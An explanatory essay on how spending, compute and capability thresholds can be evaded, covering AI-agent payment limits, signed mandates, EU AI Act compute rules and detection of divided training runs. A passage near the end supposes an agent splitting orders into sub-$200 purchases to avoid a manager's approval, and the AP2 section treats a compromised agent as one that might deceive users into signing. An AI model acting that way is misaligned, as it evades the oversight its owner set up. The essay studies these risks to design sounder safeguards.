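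The count measures turnover, which can differ greatly from money lost or spent. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC, a digital dollar, for the cryptocurrency ether and then swaps the ether for another digital dollar, MetaMask counts $20, although the wallet still holds about $10. With a limit of $15, the second swap would need approval even though the agent has not bought anything. The owner of an agent that trades often might raise the limit to avoid these prompts, which would also let larger payments through.

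MetaMask does not currently count signed messages that let someone else take tokens from the wallet towards its spending limit. Circle, the company that issues USDC, does count token approvals, which let another program withdraw up to a stated amount. It counts the full amount as soon as the agent submits the approval. If an agent approves 80 USDC for a swap that needs only 20, all 80 count towards Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month.

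This overstates what the agent has spent but correctly measures what it has put at risk, since the other program could take all 80. It also gives developers a reason to approve no more than they need. However, Circle's checks don't cancel older approvals, and a program that already has one can use it without going through Circle again.

Fireblocks suggests using the wallet's balance as a limit too, because an agent can't spend money that isn't there. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $50, the company refills it each Monday, and a rule caps spending at $20 a day. If an attacker takes control just after a refill and the company notices after *n* days that week, it loses at most

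min($50, $20 × *n*).

With a $20 daily cap and a $50 balance, an agent can lose at most $20 after one day, $40 after two and $50 from the third day on. If someone had set the daily cap to $2,000 by mistake, the loss would still stop at $50. A small balance is especially useful here because nobody can reverse the agent's transfers, whereas a cardholder can often dispute a charge.

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes budgets for a different expense, the cost of running the models. Cloudflare's gateway passes requests from a company's software to the model's provider. It blocks new requests once recorded spending reaches the budget, but it records each request's cost only after the request finishes. If the budget is $100 and the gateway has recorded $99 when 20 requests arrive together, each costing 50 cents, all 20 can go through, bringing the total to $109.

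The cost of a request depends partly on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. To guarantee that spending stayed under $100, Cloudflare would have to reserve the highest possible cost of every request, and would sometimes block requests that the budget could have covered. Going slightly over budget to avoid this is reasonable when each request costs cents, but less so when an agent is buying laptops that cost hundreds of dollars each.

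| Product | What counts | Period | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMask | Estimated value leaving the wallet | Rolling 24 hours | Owner must approve |
| Circle | Digital dollars and euros sent, and approvals at their full amount | One payment, a day, a week and a month | Refuses |
| Fireblocks | Payments it signs | One payment; an hour or a day | Refuses; can require a person's approval above a separate amount |
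| Cloudflare | Estimated cost of model use | Rolling or fixed, as the owner chooses | Blocks requests or switches to a cheaper model |
| FluxaPay | One agent's payments | Calendar month | Owner must approve or raise the limit |

Owners who never look at the settings depend on the defaults. Circle's limit is 100 USDC a month unless the owner chooses another. FluxaPay's cap carries a risk because setting it to zero turns it off. A company using ChatGPT Business can set its account to buy more credits automatically when the balance runs low. OpenAI warns that leaving the monthly limit blank makes these purchases unlimited.

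In ChatGPT's enterprise version, a company can limit spending by each user and by the whole workspace. OpenAI explains that the two limits apply independently, so raising one employee's limit doesn't increase what the company as a whole can spend. Without an overall cap, separate budgets can add up to far more than the owner intended.

### Approval for every purchase

Consumer agents currently take a stricter approach to shopping. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment method for Dots that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the payment network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so the agent and the shop never see the real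 card details.

Muse also needs approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can therefore compare gifts for hours while the user is asleep, but must wait for approval before buying one.

In effect, both companies have set the approval threshold at $0, so even a $1 purchase needs approval. They therefore don't have to choose an amount or a period over which to count spending. But this safeguard depends on users reading each request, and people who see many requests may start approving them out of habit. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. It would then have to decide how to count spending, a problem the business products already have.

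An agent's purchase can fail even if the user has approved it. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. A bank's fraud system may also reject a legitimate payment because it looks automated.

### Signed mandates

An agent that shops while its owner is away needs a way to prove what the owner authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy or how it may pay. Changing a mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature. Google announced AP2 as an open standard in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

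AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent states what it thinks the user wants. The user then approves the conditions on a trusted screen, which creates two open mandates. The checkout mandate sets conditions on the purchase, such as acceptable sellers and items, and the payment mandate covers conditions on payment, such as the budget.

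When tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs a statement of its exact contents. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and sends them with the open ones. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment conditions, and the seller checks the purchase conditions. If the agent chose tickets for $1,100, the payment check would fail. If a seller isn't sure whether an order meets the conditions, it can send the purchase back to the user for approval.

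If the user is present, they approve the finished basket directly, so open mandates are unnecessary. Some older descriptions of AP2, including PayPal's, call the two arrangements cart mandates and intent mandates.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The seller or payment company may use a language model for other work, but deterministic code must verify the mandates so that a persuasive message can't override the budget. The trusted screen where the user approves a purchase can't rely on a language model either, because a compromised agent might then show the user one purchase and obtain a signature for another.

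Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use the mandate without the matching private key. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In one published example, the mandate lasts an hour.

Stopping an agent from buying twice with one mandate is harder. The AP2 specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 does not trust the agent. A careful payment company would also keep its own record of which mandates the agent had used.

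AP2 doesn't cover some uses that owners will probably want. One open checkout mandate can't cover several separate orders, because AP2's designers have not yet settled how to prevent duplicates. The current version also has no rules for an agent that passes a task to another agent. The Fortune article argues that any authority passed on should stay within the user's original limit. Someone would then have to track both agents' spending.

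### Permission modes for work and coding

For many office tasks, the useful distinction is between reading information and acting on it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how agents called Dots use read-only tools to search a user's connected apps for ways to help. One early tester's agent noticed a missing invoice and prepared it, but sent it only after he approved.

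OpenAI similarly requires a person's approval, by default, before agents that companies build in ChatGPT take actions that can change something. Builders can also restrict the details of an action, for example by letting an agent send email only to the company's own staff. This is often more useful than allowing or blocking all email, because the same tool can send a lunch invitation or a customer database.

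Coding agents need broader permissions, since a single command can read a file, delete a folder or contact another computer. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code normally asked before editing files or running commands that could change something. Users could also choose a planning mode that proposed changes without making them, a mode that accepted file edits automatically, or a mode that skipped almost all permission prompts.

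OpenAI's Codex had separate settings for what the agent could do and when it had to ask for permission. A user could restrict it to reading, let it write within the project folder, or give it full access to the computer. The user also chose whether it should ask before going beyond those limits. The operating system enforced the restrictions, so a forbidden command failed even if the model had not identified it as forbidden.

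Separating the approval setting from the access setting lets a user reduce interruptions without removing every limit. An agent that can write only in the project folder may ruin the project if it never asks for approval, but it can't delete photographs stored elsewhere. An agent with full access could delete them even if it asks before every command, because the user might approve a command without understanding it.

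### Differences from legal and company thresholds

A payment service can apply an agent's spending limit thousands of times a day, each time before the money moves, while a provider's notice to the EU can take two weeks and Anthropic's Risk Reports come months apart. The limit can therefore prevent an individual mistake, which a notice or report can't. But a badly set limit can affect payments just as quickly. For example, an agent making a 50-cent payment every two seconds would spend $900 in an hour without exceeding a $1 per-payment cap.

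All those payments also leave records, so a company whose agents make 50,000 purchases a year could check for an unusual number just below $500. This makes bunching much easier to measure here than at a compute threshold. The company could also look up the individual requests to see whether an employee or an agent had divided them, or whether the suppliers simply charged those prices.

An agent's owner normally sets its limits and can choose ones that suit them, while governments set legal thresholds to protect the public. A household may want to approve a $50 purchase that a large company would consider trivial. Owners have less reason to think about problems the agent causes other people, such as the buyer who waited in Toronto. They can also relax a limit when it becomes inconvenient, so Fireblocks recommends that companies require two people to approve any change to the rules. Circle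 confirms changes with a code sent by email, which is a good safeguard only if the agent can't read that mailbox.

A limit may apply to the software itself. Unlike a person who splits up cash deposits to avoid reporting, a program has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, so a penalty has to fall on its owner or developer, usually after the money is gone. An agent can also respond to a refusal within seconds by trying another shop, account or tool. The limit holds only if the owner knows every way the agent can spend money or act, and puts a check on each one.

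## Splitting: one activity divided into parts below the line

An owner who checks every payment an agent makes can still miss a large purchase if nobody adds the payments together. Training runs and model updates raise the same problem. Suppose an activity has size S and a duty begins above T. If someone divides the activity equally into *n* parts, each part has size S/*n*, which is below T when

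*n* > S/T.

A $1,900 order has to be split into at least ten parts to keep each one under a $200 limit. A training project of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP has to be split into at least four to keep each one under 10^25 FLOP.

Splitting works only if the rule counts each part separately. If a company adds up everything an agent buys from one supplier in a day, ten payments to that supplier on a Monday count as a single purchase of $1,900. To keep the payments separate, the agent would have to spread them across ten suppliers or ten days. A developer that splits a training run also gains little unless it can combine the results.

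### Dividing a training run

A developer can spread computation over time, across several cloud companies or among several developers. Suppose one developer trains a model in four stages of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It rents chips from a different cloud company for each stage and moves the partly trained parameters from one to the next. No cloud company has a record of more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but training the model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU the developer must still notify the Commission, because all the computation used to train the model counts, wherever it took place.

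Waiting between stages doesn't restart the count either, because the provider's later work still belongs to the same model. The European Commission's guidelines also count work that others do on the provider's behalf, so a provider can't restart the count by hiring a contractor for the last stage. If a provider trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and merges their parameters, the resulting model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP before any further training.

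In its FAQ, the European Commission explains that it chose this broad unit for legal certainty, since it is hard to define a good boundary between minor and major changes. This favours developers in one way, because a new release from the same pre-training run as an older model may share that model's extended compliance deadline of August 2027. Outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

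The count covers only one model at a time. A developer could pre-train two specialised models separately with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and use a program to send each question to the more suitable one. The service would depend on 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training but contain no model above the threshold. The Commission would have to use its designation power to impose the extra duties.

### When another company modifies the model

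The lifecycle rule does not cover changes made by a company independent of the original provider. Otherwise, a small business that fine-tuned a large open model for its own customers could take on all the duties of the model's developer. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

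The one-third rule is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. A modification meets it if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. For example, fine-tuning on the same data takes about ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters.

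Modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't. The fixed threshold can be much stricter. If a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of that is 2 × 10^24, which is 60 times the fixed threshold. Modifiers therefore have good reason to try to estimate the original compute.

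A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it.

The rule is weakest when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies B, C and D, which are independent of A and of one another, then each take the previous company's version and train it with another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

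| Company | Compute added | Share of A's compute | Share of compute in the version it received | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^24 | – | – | 9 × 10^24 |
| B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 28% | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| C | 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 22% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| D | 2.5 × 10^24 | 28% | 18% | 1.65 × 10^25 |

No one has used more than a third of A's compute, although the three modifications together come to 83% of it. If B had made all three, it would have met the one-third criterion. Its model would also have been above 10^25, because the Commission counts the computation behind any existing parameters that a provider builds on. If A had made them, it would have had to notify the Commission as soon as it knew the total would pass 10^25. D's model has the same total, but D falls below the one-third threshold.

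Section 3.2 doesn't specify whether the "original model" in such a chain is A's model or the version that each company received. This makes no difference here, but it affects how much compute a chain can add. Three modifications could double the total if each company can add up to a third of A's compute, or raise it to about 2.4 times A's compute if each can add up to a third of the compute in the version it received.

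The general test still applies below one-third, so the European Commission could decide that D had changed the model significantly. Elsewhere, however, the Commission reassures developers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and links those circumstances to the one-third figure. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, write as compliance professionals who advise or work for companies that build on AI models. They warn that some changes take little computation but substantially alter a model's risks, so a company that checks only the one-third figure could overlook its duties.

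A similar problem arises when one company modifies a model in stages. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications by the same company add up. If B fine-tuned A's model four times, using 10^24 FLOP each time, each modification would be 11% of the original and the total would be 44%. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the guidelines elsewhere emphasise the whole lifecycle and cumulative compute. Adding the modifications together is the more sensible reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the criterion by pausing between stages.

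The guidelines also don't say who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider usually remains responsible, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes, so if A released its model openly, it might not know that B, C and D existed. A provider can demand reports in its contracts, though a licence with many such conditions may no longer count as open-source.

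The Commission believes that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The 2026 Digital Omnibus doesn't appear to have changed the criterion, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no such change in its summary of the amendments.

### Proposals for a fuller count

Before the Commission published its guidelines, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined four techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold. It compared the AI Act with President Biden's Executive Order, then still in force, and with California's vetoed SB 1047.

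The Executive Order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold. A developer might therefore have trained a model to just below the threshold, then continued training it on similar general data and called that fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have counted heavy fine-tuning, but only if the starting model was already above 10^26. The AI Act's cumulative count avoids both problems when the same provider does both the original training and the fine-tuning.

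Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or across several combined. They did not want all fine-tuning counted, because it is very common and typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

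The 15% comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between training compute and a model's prediction error. In the law they used, error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. They took a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that clearly exceeds normal variation. If *r* is the factor by which compute must grow to achieve it, then

*r*^−0.15 = 0.98, so *r* = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

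That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as efficiently as more pre-training would. They acknowledge an exception, a method that drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. A modification below 15% may therefore still matter.

In the chain of companies, B's 28% would count immediately and take the total past 10^25. If each company had used only 10%, C's modification would bring the combined share to 20%, and both modifications would count. But C would need to know how much computation B had used, and the proposal doesn't explain how C would find out.

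The other three techniques save training compute as well as dividing it.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed fix | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse: an existing model helps to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Providers need not count the training of a model used as a teacher |
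| Model expansion: a developer adds new parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | Providers count the starting model's training, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More computation for each answer | About 100 times less, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Convert the extra computation to its training equivalent and add it | Providers do not count computation used to answer users |

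Counting all the training compute solves only part of this problem. If a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then expands it with another 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But if expansion lets a developer achieve with 5 × 10^24 FLOP what would otherwise take 10^25, the model stays below the threshold even when all its compute is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed lower thresholds for models built this way.

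The tenfold adjustment for reuse is hard to justify as a general rule. It is an upper estimate, based partly on how much smaller student models were than their teachers and partly on experiments with game-playing and similar programs. In the paper's chart of distilled language models, the best ones needed 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. A tenfold lower threshold would cover many models for which reuse had saved much less computation.

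The Commission has since taken the opposite approach, leaving a teacher's training compute out of the student's total. A developer could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, keep it unreleased and sell only a student below it. The teacher itself might still be covered, since some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. The guidelines don't say whether training a student is one of them.

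Shifting computation from training to answering queries is less attractive commercially because the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. The cost may still be acceptable for a model that has few users and performs valuable tasks.

### Finding a divided training run

Rules about what to count don't help if nobody can see the parts. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud companies look for divided training runs in their records. The term "compute structuring" comes from "structuring", which means splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports. They argue from stated assumptions and don't test the method on real workloads.

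Under one proposal, a cloud company would first sort its customers' jobs by total computation, speed and the rate at which machines exchange data. It would classify a job as training if all three figures were high, and as possible training if any one was. The cutoff for examining jobs has to be below the legal threshold, because a large run may consist of many smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested cutoff is 10^24.

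The company would then add up each customer's possible training jobs over every period. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total passed the legal threshold or if the combined speed was high enough to reach it within about three years. The speed test catches a run divided over time, because completing 10^26 operations in three years takes an average of about 10^18 per second, whether in one long job or a hundred short ones.

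A developer could try to disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity, such as fake internet traffic, and can't remove the computation that training needs. A job that exceeds the limits will therefore still exceed them when disguised.

Dividing a run between sites that work at the same time is harder to detect. The sites normally have to exchange model updates, so the method involves looking for large transfers between jobs and adding those jobs together. Researchers have reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but the experiments Seferis and Fist cite used models of up to a billion parameters and only four small servers. The pair expect the remaining traffic in a frontier run would still be large and regular enough to notice.

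The method would fail if a developer could train the parts almost independently, for example as separate specialists combined at the end. DeepSeek's V4-Pro partly fits, because it drew on separately fine-tuned specialists, but most of the computation went into a shared pre-training stage before them.

Detection also depends on five assumptions about cloud companies and their customers.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
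|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training | Regulators need reports from many more companies, and any company that does not report leaves a gap |
| Cloud companies can measure jobs without reading customers' code or data | They cannot separate possible training from other work, or must intrude on customers' privacy |
| Cloud companies know who their customers are | One developer using several names looks like several small customers |
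| Cloud companies share reports with one another or with a regulator | Each company adds up only its own part |
| Developers want a new model within about 18 months | A patient developer can train slowly enough to avoid the speed test |

Sharing reports is probably the hardest condition to meet. If a developer divides 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four cloud companies, each sees only 3 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Seferis and Fist regard sharing as mainly a political problem, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. In the meantime, companies could share some information voluntarily. Developers that train in their own data centres would need a separate arrangement, because no cloud company can report on them.

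The time limit rests on a judgement about risk as well as business. Training runs typically take about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist consider the public effectively safe if detection forces an evasive developer to take three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on. This is reasonable if the concern is a secret lead over other developers, but less reassuring if the concern is a particular ability, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is still dangerous even if it takes years longer to train.

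The method would also produce false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept these because few companies can afford frontier training, so extra inspections would cost little. But running a popular chatbot also takes enormous amounts of computation at high speed, so its owner could be permanently under suspicion. Customers could declare what each job is for, but inspectors would need another way to check those declarations.

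### Small updates and combined abilities

A capability threshold has no total to divide, but a developer can still avoid triggering it by improving a model in small steps. Suppose a policy requires new safety tests whenever a model's score on some measure rises by more than 5 points, and each update adds 3. If the developer compares each version with the one before, the policy never requires the tests. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, the second update shows a rise of 6 points and triggers them.

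Tests at fixed intervals are a second safeguard, because they are required however small the updates are. Under Anthropic's current policy, a series of modest updates might get no extra analysis until the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. In the EU, providers must assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, a duty that covers even the smallest updates.

A developer also needs a way to measure how far a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They propose scoring a model on several broad abilities before and after a modification, then adding up the sizes of the changes, whether rises or falls.

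The main alternative is to look only at the largest change. Suppose three updates each raise a different ability by 2 points. The sum of the changes from the original is 6 points, while the largest is still 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes add up correctly, as long as later ones don't reverse earlier ones. They don't propose a threshold, which they consider a policy decision.

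Broad scores can miss a narrow improvement. A model could become much better at a few virology tasks while its general scientific ability hardly changed. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question would be more likely to detect this, especially with questions from the relevant field. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour broad scores because they were asked when a general-purpose model becomes a new one. A developer watching for one dangerous ability would also need the narrower comparison.

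Some abilities appear only when a model works with other software. Pacchiardi and colleagues list tools and scaffolding among the techniques that can improve results without modifying the model. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work and may run several copies of it. Giving tools to a model that can already use them doesn't modify it, although training a model to use tools does. A rule that requires tests only for new or modified models would therefore not apply when a developer gives an existing model tools it can already use.

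Two models can also exceed a threshold together when neither does alone. Under the invented biology threshold of more than eight tests out of ten, a model that passes tests 1 to 6 and another that passes tests 5 to 10 would each score six. A program that sends each test to the right model would pass all ten. If one developer made both models, it could test the combination before release. If the models come from different developers, those developers may not know that a customer is using the models together.

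European rules deal with this partly through duties on model providers. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as having systemic risk, and that providers of such models must take use by agents into account. A company that only connects existing models would normally be the provider of the resulting system, and the Act has separate rules for systems. Those rules are strictest for listed uses such as recruitment, and they don't include a capability threshold like the ones developers set for themselves.

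When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some tests had been late or incomplete. These were lapses in carrying out the policy, not signs that anyone had divided an update to avoid a test. Outsiders would find it difficult to recognise deliberate splitting, because developers also release small updates to fix faults and keep up with competitors. The most convincing evidence would be an internal record showing that staff had planned one large update and split it after learning that it would need new tests.

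### Ten purchases of $190

Splitting is easiest to see with spending limits on agents. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $200. An agent that makes ten purchases of $190 can spend $1,900 without approval. Lowering the limit to $100 wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could spend the same amount in nineteen purchases.

The company then adds a rolling cap that blocks any payment that would take the agent's total for the past 24 hours above $500. The agent can make two purchases totaling $380, but a third would bring the total to $570. It has to wait until the first two are more than 24 hours old before making two more, so ten purchases now take at least four days. The agent can still split the spending, but the manager has time to notice.

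A cap that restarts at midnight is weaker, because the agent could make two purchases at 23:50 and two more at 00:10, spending $760 in 20 minutes without exceeding $500 on either day.

Separate budgets have a similar effect. If the company runs two agents, each with its own $500 rolling cap, they can spend $760 at once. Ten agents could spend $3,800. The total can rise further if an agent can start other agents and each new one comes with its own budget. A shared cap of $500 would block the third purchase whichever agent made it.

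Even a shared rolling cap can fail if requests arrive together, as Cloudflare's budgets can. Suppose the payment service receives ten requests for $190 at once, when the recorded total is zero. If it checks all ten before recording any payment, each request appears to bring the total to only $190, so all ten pass. The service can prevent this by checking each request and reserving its amount in a single step before checking the next. The first two requests would then reserve $380, and the third would fail. If several computers process the requests, they must all use the same running total.

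| Rule in addition to approval above $200 | Spending without approval |
|---|---|
| None | $1,900 at once |
| $500 rolling cap | $380 in any 24 hours |
| $500 calendar-day cap | $760 around midnight |
| $500 rolling cap for each of two agents | $760 at once |
| $500 rolling cap, with ten requests checked before any is recorded | $1,900 at once |

An agent could still spend $380 a day under the rolling cap, or $11,400 in 30 days. The company could add a monthly cap, or require approval when purchases from one supplier total more than $200 in a week. The second rule would catch a divided order, but it would also interrupt an agent buying a $190 licence for each of ten employees as they joined.

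An agent might divide an order even if nobody told it to. If its instructions are to finish the job and avoid bothering the manager, it may choose five payments of $190 over one of $950. To find out whether a limit causes this, a tester could give agents the same shopping tasks with and without the limit, and let them place either one order or several. If agents divided 4 orders out of 100 without the limit and 30 out of 100 with it, the limit would probably account for most of the difference.

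The wording of the limit could matter too. An agent told only that the limit is $200 might reasonably treat each $190 purchase as permitted, but it would have less reason to if it were also told that the manager wants to review every large order. A tester should therefore try both versions before blaming the model or the company's instructions.

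## Repricing: the unit, the count or the line is changed

An agent can also do more under a spending limit without splitting its work. If a company caps the bill for running an agent's model at $100 and the model's price falls to a tenth, the agent can do ten times as much work before it reaches the cap. This is an example of repricing, where the activity isn't split but its measured value falls or the threshold changes. Repricing can happen because prices or accounting methods change, because a counting rule leaves out part of the work, or because whoever wrote the rule rewrites it.

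### Lines drawn in money

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own data centre therefore couldn't have used a low internal price to stay under the limit, but the calculated cost of the same training run would still have changed with market prices.

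At 40% utilisation, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. The table shows how the price of a chip-hour would have affected which models the bill covered.

| Market price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute above which the bill would apply |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
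| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the cost test makes no difference, because every model above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. Below about $1.42, the cost test starts to exempt models that the operations test would cover. A new chip that does more work for the same hourly price has the same effect as a price cut.

SB 1047 would also have raised its $100 million threshold each year with consumer prices. At 3% inflation, the threshold would have reached $116 million after five years, even if computing had become much cheaper. Legislators could instead have tied it to the price of computation, but that would only have made it an operations threshold written in dollars.

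A cost test makes more sense if its purpose is to spare developers that can't afford the duties. A developer that spends $70 million on a model probably has less money for compliance than one that spends $140 million. But buying the computation at a lower price doesn't make a model safer.

New York changed the measure when it replaced the RAISE Act's $100 million test for computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test. The new test doesn't cover a start-up with no customers that spends $150 million training a model above 10^26 operations, though the old one would have. If a subsidiary of a retail group with $20 billion in revenue trains a similar model for $60 million, the new test covers it even though it spent less than the old limit, because affiliates' revenue counts.

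A revenue test does not loosen as computing gets cheaper, and it places the heaviest duties on companies that can pay for them. Its weakness is that a company can build a very capable model years before it earns much. In California, such a company would still have the basic reporting duties but would not need to publish a safety framework.

### Whose revenue it is

Accounting rules sometimes allow two revenue figures for the same sales, even though auditors check revenue and it may seem a firmer measure than an estimate of training cost. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, although Axios and other outlets had reported $70 billion in September. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted a fair comparison with Anthropic, and the difference did not reflect lost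 sales.

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer pays a partner $100 for access to Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the partner's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting standards, but OpenAI's revenue would be 40% higher under Anthropic's method.

The accounting test is whether a company is the principal in a sale or an agent for another seller. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says this depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. She says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. The choice matters less for Anthropic, whose revenue would fall by about 6% to 10%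 if it switched to net reporting.

Both companies are so far above $500 million that neither method could exempt them from California's heavier duties, but the choice of method could matter for a smaller developer. Suppose customers pay $560 million for its models, including $300 million through cloud partners that keep a quarter. Its revenue is $560 million if it counts the full price and $485 million if it leaves out the partners' $75 million.

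California's SB 53 refers to "gross revenues", which normally means revenue before expenses. That wording supports using the higher figure but may not be decisive. If the developer is only an agent in the partner sales, the $75 million was never its revenue, so there is no expense to add back. The developer would have to persuade its auditors that it is only an agent and show investors a smaller company. Investors prefer high revenue, which probably does more than the legal wording to discourage developers from avoiding the threshold this way.

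Annualised revenue can also mislead in the other direction. It projects recent sales over a full year, while SB 53 uses the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer whose monthly revenue grew by the same percentage each month, from $5 million in January to $80 million in December, would report annualised revenue of $960 million. It would have earned only about $340 million that year, so the heavier duties would not apply to it the next year.

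### A $100 cap when models get cheaper

For an agent, the number of tasks that a budget allows is

*N* = *L*/*p*,

where *L* is the cap and *p* is the cost of running the model for one task. At $2 a task, a $100 cap allows 50 tasks. At 20 cents, it allows 500, although the owner hasn't touched the settings.

Price cuts this large can come quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by 80% in the summer of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability*. The same cap on Terra spending then allowed five times as much work. According to an index cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*, prices for leading American models as a group fell by almost a quarter within about a month that summer, enough to let an agent do almost a third more work under an unchanged cap.

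The agent still can't spend more than $100, so the cap works for an owner who only wants to limit spending. It fails if the owner was also relying on it to limit how much the agent does between reviews. If the agent sends one email per task and 2% of emails contain a serious mistake, the owner should expect one bad email per $100 at the old price and ten at the new one. A separate cap on the number of emails would allow the same number at either price.

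Repricing can also tighten a limit. If the owner of an agent with a $100 budget switches to a model that costs $10 a task, the agent stops after ten tasks and may leave the work half done. The owner will notice that quickly, but has no reason to check an agent that does ten times as much while staying within its budget.

### One model, several totals

Prices don't affect the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a model's total depends on which computation the European Commission requires its provider to count. The model with 200 billion parameters from the earlier example took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train directly. Its developer might also use synthetic data, or draw on a specialist model that it trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. In the table, distilling another model is assumed to take 10^23 FLOP.

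| What the developer adds | Total under the EU's rules | Must it notify? | Total with the excluded computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Private synthetic data, generated with 10^24 FLOP | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| The same data, publicly accessible | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| The specialist, by merging its parameters | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.16 × 10^25 |
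| The specialist, by distillation | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | 1.17 × 10^25 |
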